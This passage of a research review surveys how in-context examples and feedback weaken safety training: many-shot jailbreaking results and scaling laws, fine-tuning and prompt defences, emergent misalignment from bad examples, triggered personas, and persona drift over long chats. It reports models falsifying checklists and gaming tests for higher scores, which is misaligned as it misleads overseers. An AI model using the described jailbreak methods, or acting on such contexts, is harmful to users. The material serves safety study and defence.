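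That could change if open-source developers release such agents and they prove much more capable. Companies might also keep them for internal research and sell only tested snapshots. Subramani and colleagues are unsure how likely this is. If it happened, the agents that are hardest to oversee would work inside the companies that build them, where outsiders would have little chance to examine what they had learned.

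## Does safety training limit what examples in the prompt can bring out?

The odds calculation that illustrated the selection view used invented numbers. In it, safety training made a bad disposition a thousand times less likely, and a prompt writer could cancel this with ten more examples. Researchers have since measured how real models respond as the number of examples grows, and whether training changes the pattern.

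Safety training could delay a behaviour, so that it first appears after, say, 100 examples instead of 20 and then increases much as before. It could make the behaviour increase less with each further example. It could also remove the behaviour, so that no number of examples brings it out. A test with a short prompt might give the same reassuring result in all three cases.

### How often Claude 2.0 complied

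In the main study, Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave models prompts with up to a few hundred examples of a behaviour that developers try to suppress through safety training. A new request followed the examples, and a classifier judged whether the model complied. On a set of labelled answers, the classifier was right about 98% of the time. Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 complied with four kinds of harmful request.

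| Examples in the prompt | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at 205 examples, but a tester who stopped at eight would have concluded that safety training had worked almost perfectly.

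Some behaviours needed far fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight examples of an assistant doing so. After about 128 examples of yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. The weakness was therefore not specific to one company's training.

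### The power law

Compliance rates are not much use when they are close to zero. A model that complies once in ten thousand attempts and one that complies once in a million will probably both score zero in a test of a few hundred requests. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers, which is $-\ln p$ for an answer to which the model gives probability $p$. It is 0 for an answer the model is certain to give and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%, so a lower value means a more likely answer.

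Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples. $C$ sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly examples make it more likely. $K$ is the part that remains no matter how many examples are added. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Its intercept, the height at one example, depends on $C$, and its slope depends on $\alpha$.

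An invented example shows why it matters which of these quantities training changes. Suppose that $C=4.6$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$, and that every request is equally hard.

| Examples | Probability at the start | After training doubles $C$ | After training halves $\alpha$ | After training cuts $\alpha$ to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 32% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 64 | 56% | 32% | 20% | 1% |
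| 256 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 1% |
| 4,096 | 93% | 87% | 56% | 1% |

Doubling $C$ means the model needs four times as many examples to reach each probability, but it still reaches it. Halving $\alpha$ slows the rise and squares the number of examples needed, so 16 becomes 256. With $\alpha$ at zero, examples have no effect. Training could also cap the probability by increasing $K$. If $K$ were 4.6, the probability could never exceed 1%.

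Safety training looks more effective under the power law than in the odds calculation. Doubling $C$ in this example cuts the starting probability a hundredfold and multiplies the number of examples needed by four. In the odds calculation, where each example doubled the odds, a hundredfold cut added only about seven examples, however many the prompt already had. A long enough prompt still succeeds in both cases, provided that $\alpha$ is above zero and $K$ is zero in the power law.

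Anil and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. This would be worrying if it held generally, because larger models can usually cause more harm. But the exponent may not always depend on size. In an older family of models, a formula with the same exponent for all sizes fitted the results on two harmless tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics. In that formula, size changed only the level at which the curve flattened out. The formula didn't fit the results on psychopathic traits.

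Claude 2.0's base model showed the same kind of curve when it learned six ordinary tasks, including logic puzzles and trivia, from examples. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that harmful examples work through the same mechanisms as useful ones. If so, developers might struggle to stop a model from learning from harmful examples without also impairing useful learning.

### What ordinary safety training changed

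The researchers measured the curve repeatedly during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, and neither reduced the exponent. The finished model was less likely to insult or deceive people when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples weakened this effect as quickly as before. Training had therefore increased the number of examples needed to bring out these behaviors.

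Training aimed directly at the problem did no better. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give good answers to prompts with up to ten bad examples, then tested it with up to 30. The intercept rose again, while the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result in a smaller version of Claude 2.0. $K$ did not change noticeably either. In its summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic wrote that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

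Making a jailbreak require more examples is less useful when context windows are long enough to fit them. People can also combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks, which lowers the intercept again and shortens the prompt they need.

The exponent is an imperfect measure of how quickly examples make the model more likely to comply, because it is based on the probability of an exact harmful answer. Such an answer may be several paragraphs long, and any exact text of that length is very improbable. In the training experiments, the negative log-likelihood was over 100 for insults and over 500 for answers about deception. Examples can lower these figures partly by showing the model what style and length of answer to expect, which has little to do with its tendency to comply. There is no obvious reason for safety training to affect this part of the curve, so the exponent might stay the same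 even if safety training makes the tendency to comply grow more slowly as examples are added.

In one test, adding text to the prompt worked better than training. With 205 harmful examples, putting 20 examples of refusals before them lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Warning the model before and after the prompt that someone might be trying to trick it lowered the rate to 2%. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how much such warnings would reduce the model's usefulness. These results fit the selection view quite well, since a warning gives the model a reason to treat the examples as someone else's text, while 20 refusals are weak evidence against 205 examples. A product with safeguards around the model may therefore resist prompts that the model alone would not.

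### A Bayesian version of the curve

The power law describes the curve without explaining it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived another formula by assuming that the model treats examples as evidence about which task it is doing. For a behaviour that matches the examples and an alternative that does not, the probability of the next matching example is

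$$p_n=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,\kappa n+1}+\rho_-P_-^{\,\kappa n+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,\kappa n}+\rho_-P_-^{\,\kappa n}}.$$

The terms are:

- $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$, the prior weights of the behaviour and of the alternative, before any examples;
- $P_+$ and $P_-$, the probabilities that the behaviour and the alternative give to such an example;
- $\kappa$, the efficiency of learning, which measures how much evidence the model gets from each example.

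Suppose $P_+$ is 0.8, $P_-$ is 0.08, the behaviour has a prior weight of one in a million, and $\kappa$ is 1. With no examples, $p_0$ is about 0.08. Each example multiplies the odds of the behaviour by ten, so six examples make the two explanations equally likely. $p_6$ is therefore 0.44, halfway between 0.08 and 0.8. With more examples, $p_n$ approaches 0.8.

Suppose training changes one term at a time. If it cuts the prior weight to one in a billion, the onset comes later, and it takes nine examples to reach the same point. If it halves $\kappa$, it takes twelve, because each example counts for less. If it lowers $P_+$ to 0.08, examples have no effect, because the model no longer represents the behaviour as distinct. Fitting the formula before and after training should therefore show which term changed.

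This depends on the formula being roughly right. Arora and colleagues compared it with the power law and two other curves. On small models trained on artificial data, all four fitted the full results about equally well. When they fitted each curve to only the first 5% of the results and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the smallest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. On real language models, most of the differences between the curves were not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues did not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The formula also assumes that all the examples are identical, which real ones aren't.

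### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

This is hard to study in real models because nobody knows what prior weights pretraining gave them. Arora and colleagues instead trained small transformers, with up to 16 layers, on text generated by five artificial sources, each of which produced symbols according to its own hidden rules. The sources appeared equally often, so their prior weights should have been equal. The fitted weights came out roughly equal, which is some evidence that the formula measured what it should.

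They then tried two methods of making the models favour one source and suppress the other four. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model only on text from the favoured source. In direct preference optimization, or DPO, they trained it on pairs of texts to make the favoured one more probable relative to the other. After different amounts of training, they gave the model examples from a suppressed source to see whether it would continue them.

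Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' prior weights strongly towards the favoured source but left most of what they had learned about the other sources intact, so examples in the prompt could still bring back the suppressed behaviour. Much more fine-tuning also made the models worse at the suppressed sources. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their prior weights shifted, so an amount that suppressed a behaviour in a small model might not be enough for a large one.

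DPO changed what the models had learned about all five sources and made even the favoured source's text less probable. Other researchers had seen this problem before. DPO rewards a larger gap between the two texts in a pair, and a model can widen the gap by making both less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. The four curves also fitted less well as DPO continued, so the fitted terms for DPO are harder to interpret. Of the two methods, DPO came closer to removing the unwanted behaviour for a given amount of training, but it also damaged the wanted behaviour.

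These models had at most 114 million parameters, and the "behaviours" were statistical patterns in strings of symbols. To test real models, Arora and colleagues used prompts that filled the context windows of seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, which had 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model. On harmful requests and three tests of undesirable personality traits, the instruct version put less prior weight on the bad behaviour. With enough examples, the weight on that behaviour still rose to its maximum in both versions.

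Arora and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning changes which task a model expects but not what it knows about the tasks. They suggested that developers may simply use too little computation for instruction tuning compared with pretraining. The comparison supports their conclusion for this one pair of models. The result also agrees with what Anil and colleagues found using a different formula and different models, so a later onset is the best-supported effect of ordinary safety training in models of that period.

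### Training that flattened the curve

Anil and colleagues left open whether a different way of fine-tuning might work better. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that ended with an appropriate answer. Others were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included so that the model would keep its ability to chat and to learn from examples.

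They combined this with input sanitization, in which the company running the model removes the special markers that set off the assistant's turns from a user's text. The training data included attacks adapted to this defence. Two other language models judged the answers to the longest prompts, which had 28 examples in one of the four tests and 48 in the other three. The table shows the verdicts of one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for prompts without sanitization.

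| Test | Appropriate answers before | Appropriate answers after | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 56% | 98% | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 99% | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 79% | 96% | +0.002 |
| Insults, same source as training | 4% | 100% | +0.001 |

A negative slope means that further examples still made bad answers more likely. After fine-tuning, only one of the four tests had a negative slope, and it was flatter than before. Within the range tested, the training had stopped the rise in bad answers in three tests and slowed it in the fourth, rather than only delaying the behaviour.

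The fine-tuning seems to have done little harm to ordinary in-context learning. One task gave the model strings of ones and zeros with the matching strings of "odds" and "evens", but no instructions, so it had to work out the rule from the examples. The fine-tuned model did this as well as the original. Its average score on MT-Bench was 7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 before fine-tuning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

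The fine-tuned model's style in ordinary conversation got worse. In long, harmless chats, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, and thought that more varied training conversations would correct this.

The researchers also tried adding vectors to the model's internal activity to help it tell its own words from the user's. The vectors were either too weak to stop the attacks or so strong that they also disrupted the model's normal use of the context. Anil and colleagues had feared this trade-off, but the success of fine-tuning suggests that it is avoidable, at least in a small model.

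The two studies reach different conclusions about what fine-tuning does to the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because it included attacks adapted to sanitization. Without those attacks, the model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts could also explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so their model had to generalise to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48, so a flat curve in their tests is weaker evidence than one at lengths beyond those used in training.

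The researchers' own projection also suggests that the training did not fully remove the vulnerability. For the test that still had a negative slope, they estimated that jailbreaks would start to work at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. They noted that training on longer attacks might solve this. A developer would then have to keep lengthening the training prompts as context windows grew.

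### Newer models

Developers were using training of this kind by 2024. According to Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), targeted fine-tuning neutralised many-shot prompts with as many as 256 examples. But in outside tests of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues could still bring out harmful behaviour, and before Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning, the model gave appropriate answers to only 56% of one set of harmful requests after 48 examples. Meta's training may have worked on the prompts Meta tested but not on those other researchers used.

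Many models released since then reason at length before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice what a prompt is doing. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports tests that varied the length of many-shot prompts and the amount of computation a model spent on reasoning. For any fixed prompt length, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, though in some cases a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful. The result doesn't show that a fixed amount of reasoning would be enough to resist prompts of every length.

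Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B are now several generations old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how often a model released in 2026 would comply. The method of testing at several prompt lengths still applies, because a single good result on a long prompt cannot show whether training has removed the harmful behavior or whether more examples would bring it out. Suppose a developer finds that a new model gives harmful answers with a probability of 1% after 256 examples. After 4,096 examples, the probability will still be 1% if the exponent is zero, but 32% if the exponent is 0.5 and $K$ is zero. At about 125 tokens an example, as Ackerman and Panickssery's projection implies, 4,096 examples take up roughly 512,000 tokens, about half of a million-token context window.

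## Can narrow examples or feedback in the context cause wider misconduct?

Examples of insults in a model's context make it more likely to insult people. A developer can test for such effects one at a time by showing the model examples of each fault that matters. Testing would be much harder if examples of one fault could cause others.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning a model's weights on a narrow task can cause wider misconduct. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, in conversations unrelated to code it gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans.

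### Bad advice in the prompt

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, produced a similar effect without changing any weights. They gave models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) misaligned examples from one narrow area, then asked them harmless questions about other subjects. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the area. Some models gave misaligned answers after only two examples.

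Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning before answering did not reliably protect them. Longer reasoning worked better against many-shot prompts, perhaps because those end in a harmful request that the model can notice and refuse, whereas the final question here is harmless.

Afonin and colleagues think the effect comes from a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow the context. Models gave fewer misaligned answers when told to put safety first, and more when told to put the context first. These results fit their explanation, but an instruction to be safe would probably reduce bad answers whatever their cause.

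Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied what in the context causes the spread. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports in two forms. One presented the answers as an assistant's replies to users, followed by a new question and a space for the next reply, and the other presented the same answers as documents to consult. Another model graded Gemini's replies to 64 questions, and a reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

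Across ten sets of finance answers, 30.6% of Gemini's replies were misaligned when the answers in its context looked like an assistant's replies, compared with 0.6% when they looked like documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The finance figures were similar on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime (28.6% and 1.1%). One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. Given the assistant's reckless replies, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt.

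Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation of a single set of finance answers.

| How the eight answers appeared | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| An assistant's replies, with a space for the next one | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

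The instruction to imitate had no such effect when the documents contained sensible advice. The effect in Gemini therefore required both the harmful text and an instruction to imitate it.

An agent could also encounter harmful text in its tool results. When the final message asked for more of the same, Gemini gave misaligned replies roughly 45% to 52% of the time, whether the harmful answers were its own earlier messages or tool results. Grok 4.1 gave them in 35% of cases for finance and 19% for sports after its own messages, but in less than 2% after tool results. In the four tests where the researchers added a system message marking the text as untrusted evidence, Gemini's rate of misaligned replies fell from between 40% and 56% to zero.

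Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and only a weak one in Kimi K2.5. Even in Gemini, the gap between the two finance versions was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts because the model refused more often. Many-shot prompts, by contrast, have a stronger effect when they contain more examples.

Rates are also hard to compare between studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the score that counts as misaligned. They studied fine-tuned models, but the same problem arises in in-context studies. A person who checked 80 of the replies from Liu and colleagues' later tests found 20 misaligned ones that the judge had missed and none that it had wrongly flagged, so the rates in those tests are probably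 too low.

### Harmless facts about a harmful person

The examples in a prompt do not have to be harmful. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, describes giving Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers made up of true facts about Adolf Hitler, without naming him. One answer gave the speaker's birthplace as Austria, near the German border, and others covered his favourite music and daily habits.

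After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers to questions such as "What is your name?" Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. A filter that checked each fact for harmful content would have blocked none of them.

Berczi and colleagues also made the character depend on a trigger. They put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then identified as Hitler almost every time the question had tags, and otherwise stayed closer to the normal assistant. A tester who didn't know about the tags could easily miss the character.

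The method failed with three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, even with 90 examples. The old bird names, which brought out a 19th-century character when used for fine-tuning, had essentially no such effect in the prompt. The researchers suggest that examples in the prompt can bring out a character only if it is coherent and common in the pretraining data. This supports the selection view and also means that fine-tuning can produce some changes that this amount of context cannot.

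One reader tried to replicate the experiment and found that Llama often described the unnamed person instead of speaking as him. The reader suspected role-play, and the researchers agreed that the effect is "largely role-play". A user who gets harmful advice may not care whether the model was role-playing, but role-play should be easier to prevent, for example by telling the model not to adopt the character.

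### When the context contains a score

Feedback can also lead a model towards behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model with fixed weights uses feedback in its context to raise a score in ways that defeat the score's purpose. In an experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that the toxicity was a side effect, because it was not part of the score.

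In a test of whether a grader's scores could become misleading, GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of GPT-3.5 graded them and suggested changes. The grader's scores rose, but scores from human readers levelled off and then fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores was smaller, and the human scores rose in later rounds.

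The grader may have become more generous as it read the shared history, so its scores could have risen without the writer pursuing higher scores or learning to fool it. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which graded each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the original grader's scores and the human scores was also statistically insignificant when the writer and the grader saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

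The gaming is easier to recognise in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024). A user asks the model to confirm that every item on a checklist for an expensive experiment is done, but some of the model's own items are not. If the model reports this honestly, it gets a low score. It then sees the score, reflects on how to do better, and tries again in the same context.

GPT-4o mini never gamed the checklist in 10,240 single attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. Some increase is expected because each run includes several attempts. But the 95% upper bound on the rate per single attempt is about 0.03%, so even ten independent attempts would lead to gaming less than 0.3% of the time. The feedback itself must therefore have made a difference. With reflection, more capable models gamed the checklist in up to 97% of runs.

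The test made gaming unusually attractive because there was no honest way to get a high score. The prompt also stated that the highest scores went to helpful, correct and harmless answers, so a low score for an honest report falsely suggested that the report was wrong. In the most serious task, where a model could rewrite the code that calculated its reward, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini did so without further training.

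*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a less deliberate kind of failure in newer models. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failing test and could revise its program. All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote worse programs after this feedback than on their first attempt. When the tests were correct, Claude's programs improved from turn to turn.

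Most models rarely cheated by writing the expected output for a particular test directly into the program. For most models, 40% to 70% of the errors came from changing the program to solve a different problem from the one assigned, often because the model concluded that it had misread the original. This is closer to misplaced trust in the tests than to misconduct, since nobody had told the models that the tests could be wrong.

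Training can make this problem better or worse. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to improve its code over several turns, the number of these errors rose from 229 to 855. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data reduced the errors to 85, but the model did slightly worse on another coding benchmark. They think the model had become more reluctant to act on feedback.

Other researchers study agents that keep what they learn from feedback. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes an agent that gradually stops using its tools after solving tasks without them. *SEABench* (2026) tests whether ordinary pressure from users, without an attack, can teach an agent habits that later become unsafe. Its definition of such agents includes those that update their own weights, so its results are not only about in-context learning.

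The evidence that narrow bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects is stronger for examples than for feedback. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested each task separately, so their in-context results do not show whether a model that falsified a checklist would then behave badly elsewhere.

### A character, a conflict or a score

Berczi and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that a model can take on a character, because their prompt contained neither harmful examples nor a score. There is also evidence from inside fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features related to traits such as deception and sarcasm. Strengthening individual features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers, and adjusting them brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers traced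 these features to pretraining text about villains and domination. Liu and colleagues tried a steering test of this kind on the in-context effect and got a negative result.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain their main result. A model that continues any pattern when asked will give bad answers after bad examples and good answers after good ones, without imitating any character. Labelling the answers as bad examples stopped the effect, but that version of the prompt also contained no request to continue them.

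An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the stated reason for the answers, while keeping the answers and the request to continue the same. In one prompt, the bad financial advice could come from an adviser who wants clients to lose money, and in another, from an adviser who trusts a discredited textbook. If the model is imitating a character, only the first prompt should lead to harmful advice about loneliness. If it is just following the request, both prompts should have the same effect. Betley and colleagues made a similar change in training and got the same result as inoculation prompting.

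Testing whether a model is pursuing a score requires a different experiment. A researcher could let a model learn to falsify the checklist, then copy the session several times and change one thing in each copy. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation.

| Change | Imitating a dishonest character | Conflict between instructions | Pursuing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user announces that accurate reports will now score highest | Still falsifies at first | Reports accurately | Reports accurately |
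| The user asks an unrelated question with no score | Misconduct spreads | Answers normally | Answers normally |
| A system message puts honesty first, but falsifying still scores highest | Falsifies somewhat less | Reports accurately | Still falsifies |

The announcement has to come before any accurate report earns a high score. Otherwise, a model that copies its best-scoring attempts would look the same as one that pursues the score. Real models may also combine these mechanisms, so the results might not match any column exactly.

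In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy a wrong test, then changed it back when a correct test failed on the next turn. This looks more like following the latest feedback than adopting a lasting character, but the evidence is limited and doesn't show whether GPT-5 was trying to raise its score or believed each test.

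## Does behaviour change over long conversations?

GPT-5's programs changed from one turn to the next. Companies that run chatbots have also reported slower changes, which show up only after many turns.

Microsoft gave early testers access to its Bing chatbot in February 2023. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful answers in the wrong tone. Two days later, Microsoft capped sessions at five turns, each a question and a reply, and told users to clear the context before starting again. It said very long sessions could confuse the model. The cap had little effect on most people, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, Microsoft later raised the cap to six turns and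 then eight.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. The word "degrade" is imprecise, because a long chat doesn't change the model's weights.

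People use "drift" for several different changes. Suppose a chatbot has instructions to write formally, and someone talks to it all evening:

- It begins to write casually, so it is following its instructions less.
- It praises a business plan that it criticised earlier, because the user kept defending the plan. It is agreeing with the user.
- It reads a long essay on taxation and then answers a neutral question about tax differently. Its stated beliefs have changed.
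- It gives dangerous advice that it refused to give at the start. Its refusals have weakened.

A chatbot could do any one of these without the others, and evidence about one says little about the rest.

### What developers have measured since

OpenAI has changed both its models and the software around them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system may switch to a different model for individual messages when a conversation turns to a sensitive topic (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions.

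OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new test of long conversations, based on real situations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that further training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

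OpenAI did not publish the starting rates for the May results, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 64% to 96%. A rate already above 95% cannot rise by half, so the two tests must differ in difficulty or in what they count. Neither figure describes long chats in general.

More context can also make a model more careful. In the May update, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take earlier messages into account, because an ordinary question can mean something different after an hour of talk about despair. A separate model writes short notes about serious risks, which the system can load into later conversations for a limited time. With these changes, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations.

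Anthropic published comparable tests of Claude in December 2025.

| Model | Appropriate replies to single high-risk messages | Appropriate behaviour in conversations of several turns | Recovery in conversations begun by older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The drop between the first two columns of results is not a measure of drift, because the conversations also tested other skills, such as asking clarifying questions and offering help without being overbearing. Still, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were 1.4 points apart on single messages and 30 points apart in conversations, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed most of the difference between them.

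The last column comes from real conversations that users shared as feedback. Older Claude models sometimes handled these conversations badly, and the newer model had to continue them from the middle, with the earlier replies presented as its own. Opus 4.5 usually recovered from the bad replies.

### Instructions that fade

In the standard early study of instruction drift, Li and colleagues (2024) had copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Li and colleagues suspected attention decay. Attention weights add up to one, so every new message leaves a smaller share for the instructions. If a 200-token instruction matched the model's queries only as well as the rest of the text, it would get 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2% in a context of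 10,000. Li and colleagues proposed a modified softmax that reserves a minimum share for the instructions.

The fading seen in LLaMA-2-70B, an old model, also occurs in newer ones. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated the student's latest messages on a 0-to-54 clinical scale of ADHD symptoms.

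| What the researchers did during the conversation | Average score after 4 turns | Average score after 28 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder to stay in character, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Full description of the character again, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| New instruction about the symptoms that had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 |

The software removed each reminder after one reply. Scores stayed roughly steady in the stretches that followed a reminder and fell in the others, although the others included the opening stretch, before any reminder. Reminding the model only when its score had moved worked no better overall than reminding it on a schedule. The tailored instructions worked best by far, but part of their advantage may come from targeting the test, because the model that wrote them saw the ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score.

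In earlier work that Leins and colleagues cite, models' spontaneous conversation drifted, but they still answered in character when someone questioned them directly. The models could still use the information in their context but expressed it less, so "forgetting" may be the wrong word for this drift.

A distracted student is an unusual character for a chatbot, so a model that loses the character probably drifts back towards its ordinary manner. Such drift would weaken safety rules that exist only in a prompt, as in Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, where the protection faded as unrelated text followed. But it is not evidence that behaviour learned in safety training fades too.

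### A model in which drift levels off

*Drift No More* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each turn's errors add to those of the last, and did not find the steady build-up this would produce. Such a build-up would make every long enough conversation go wrong.

They used two tasks. In one, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as three bullet points in an academic tone, while new requests pushed it to be chatty and add anecdotes. The other used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, with the tested model playing the customer. At each turn they compared the model's probabilities for the next token, $q_t$, with those of GPT-4.1, $p_t$, which also saw the original goal. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

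$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they separate. They then described how it changes:

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic push from imperfect use of the context, $\eta_t$ is random noise of limited size, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. Dongre and colleagues estimated the push by fitting a straight line, $g_t(D_t)=a+bD_t$. If $b$ is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink on the next turn. The push is zero at the equilibrium, $D^*=-a/b$.

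For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, they estimated $a=15.507$ and $b=-1.049$. Without noise, the next divergence is $15.507-0.049D_t$. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is $29.202-0.432D_t$. The table starts both models at an invented divergence of 5.

| Turn | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 19.9 |

The larger model's divergence settles at once, while the smaller model's overshoots and then approaches 20.4. If a reminder took 5 points off the larger model's next value, its divergence would fall from 14.8 to 9.8, then rise to 15.0 on the following turn. On these estimates, the effect of a single reminder lasts about one turn, which fits Leins and colleagues' finding that scores fell again between reminders.

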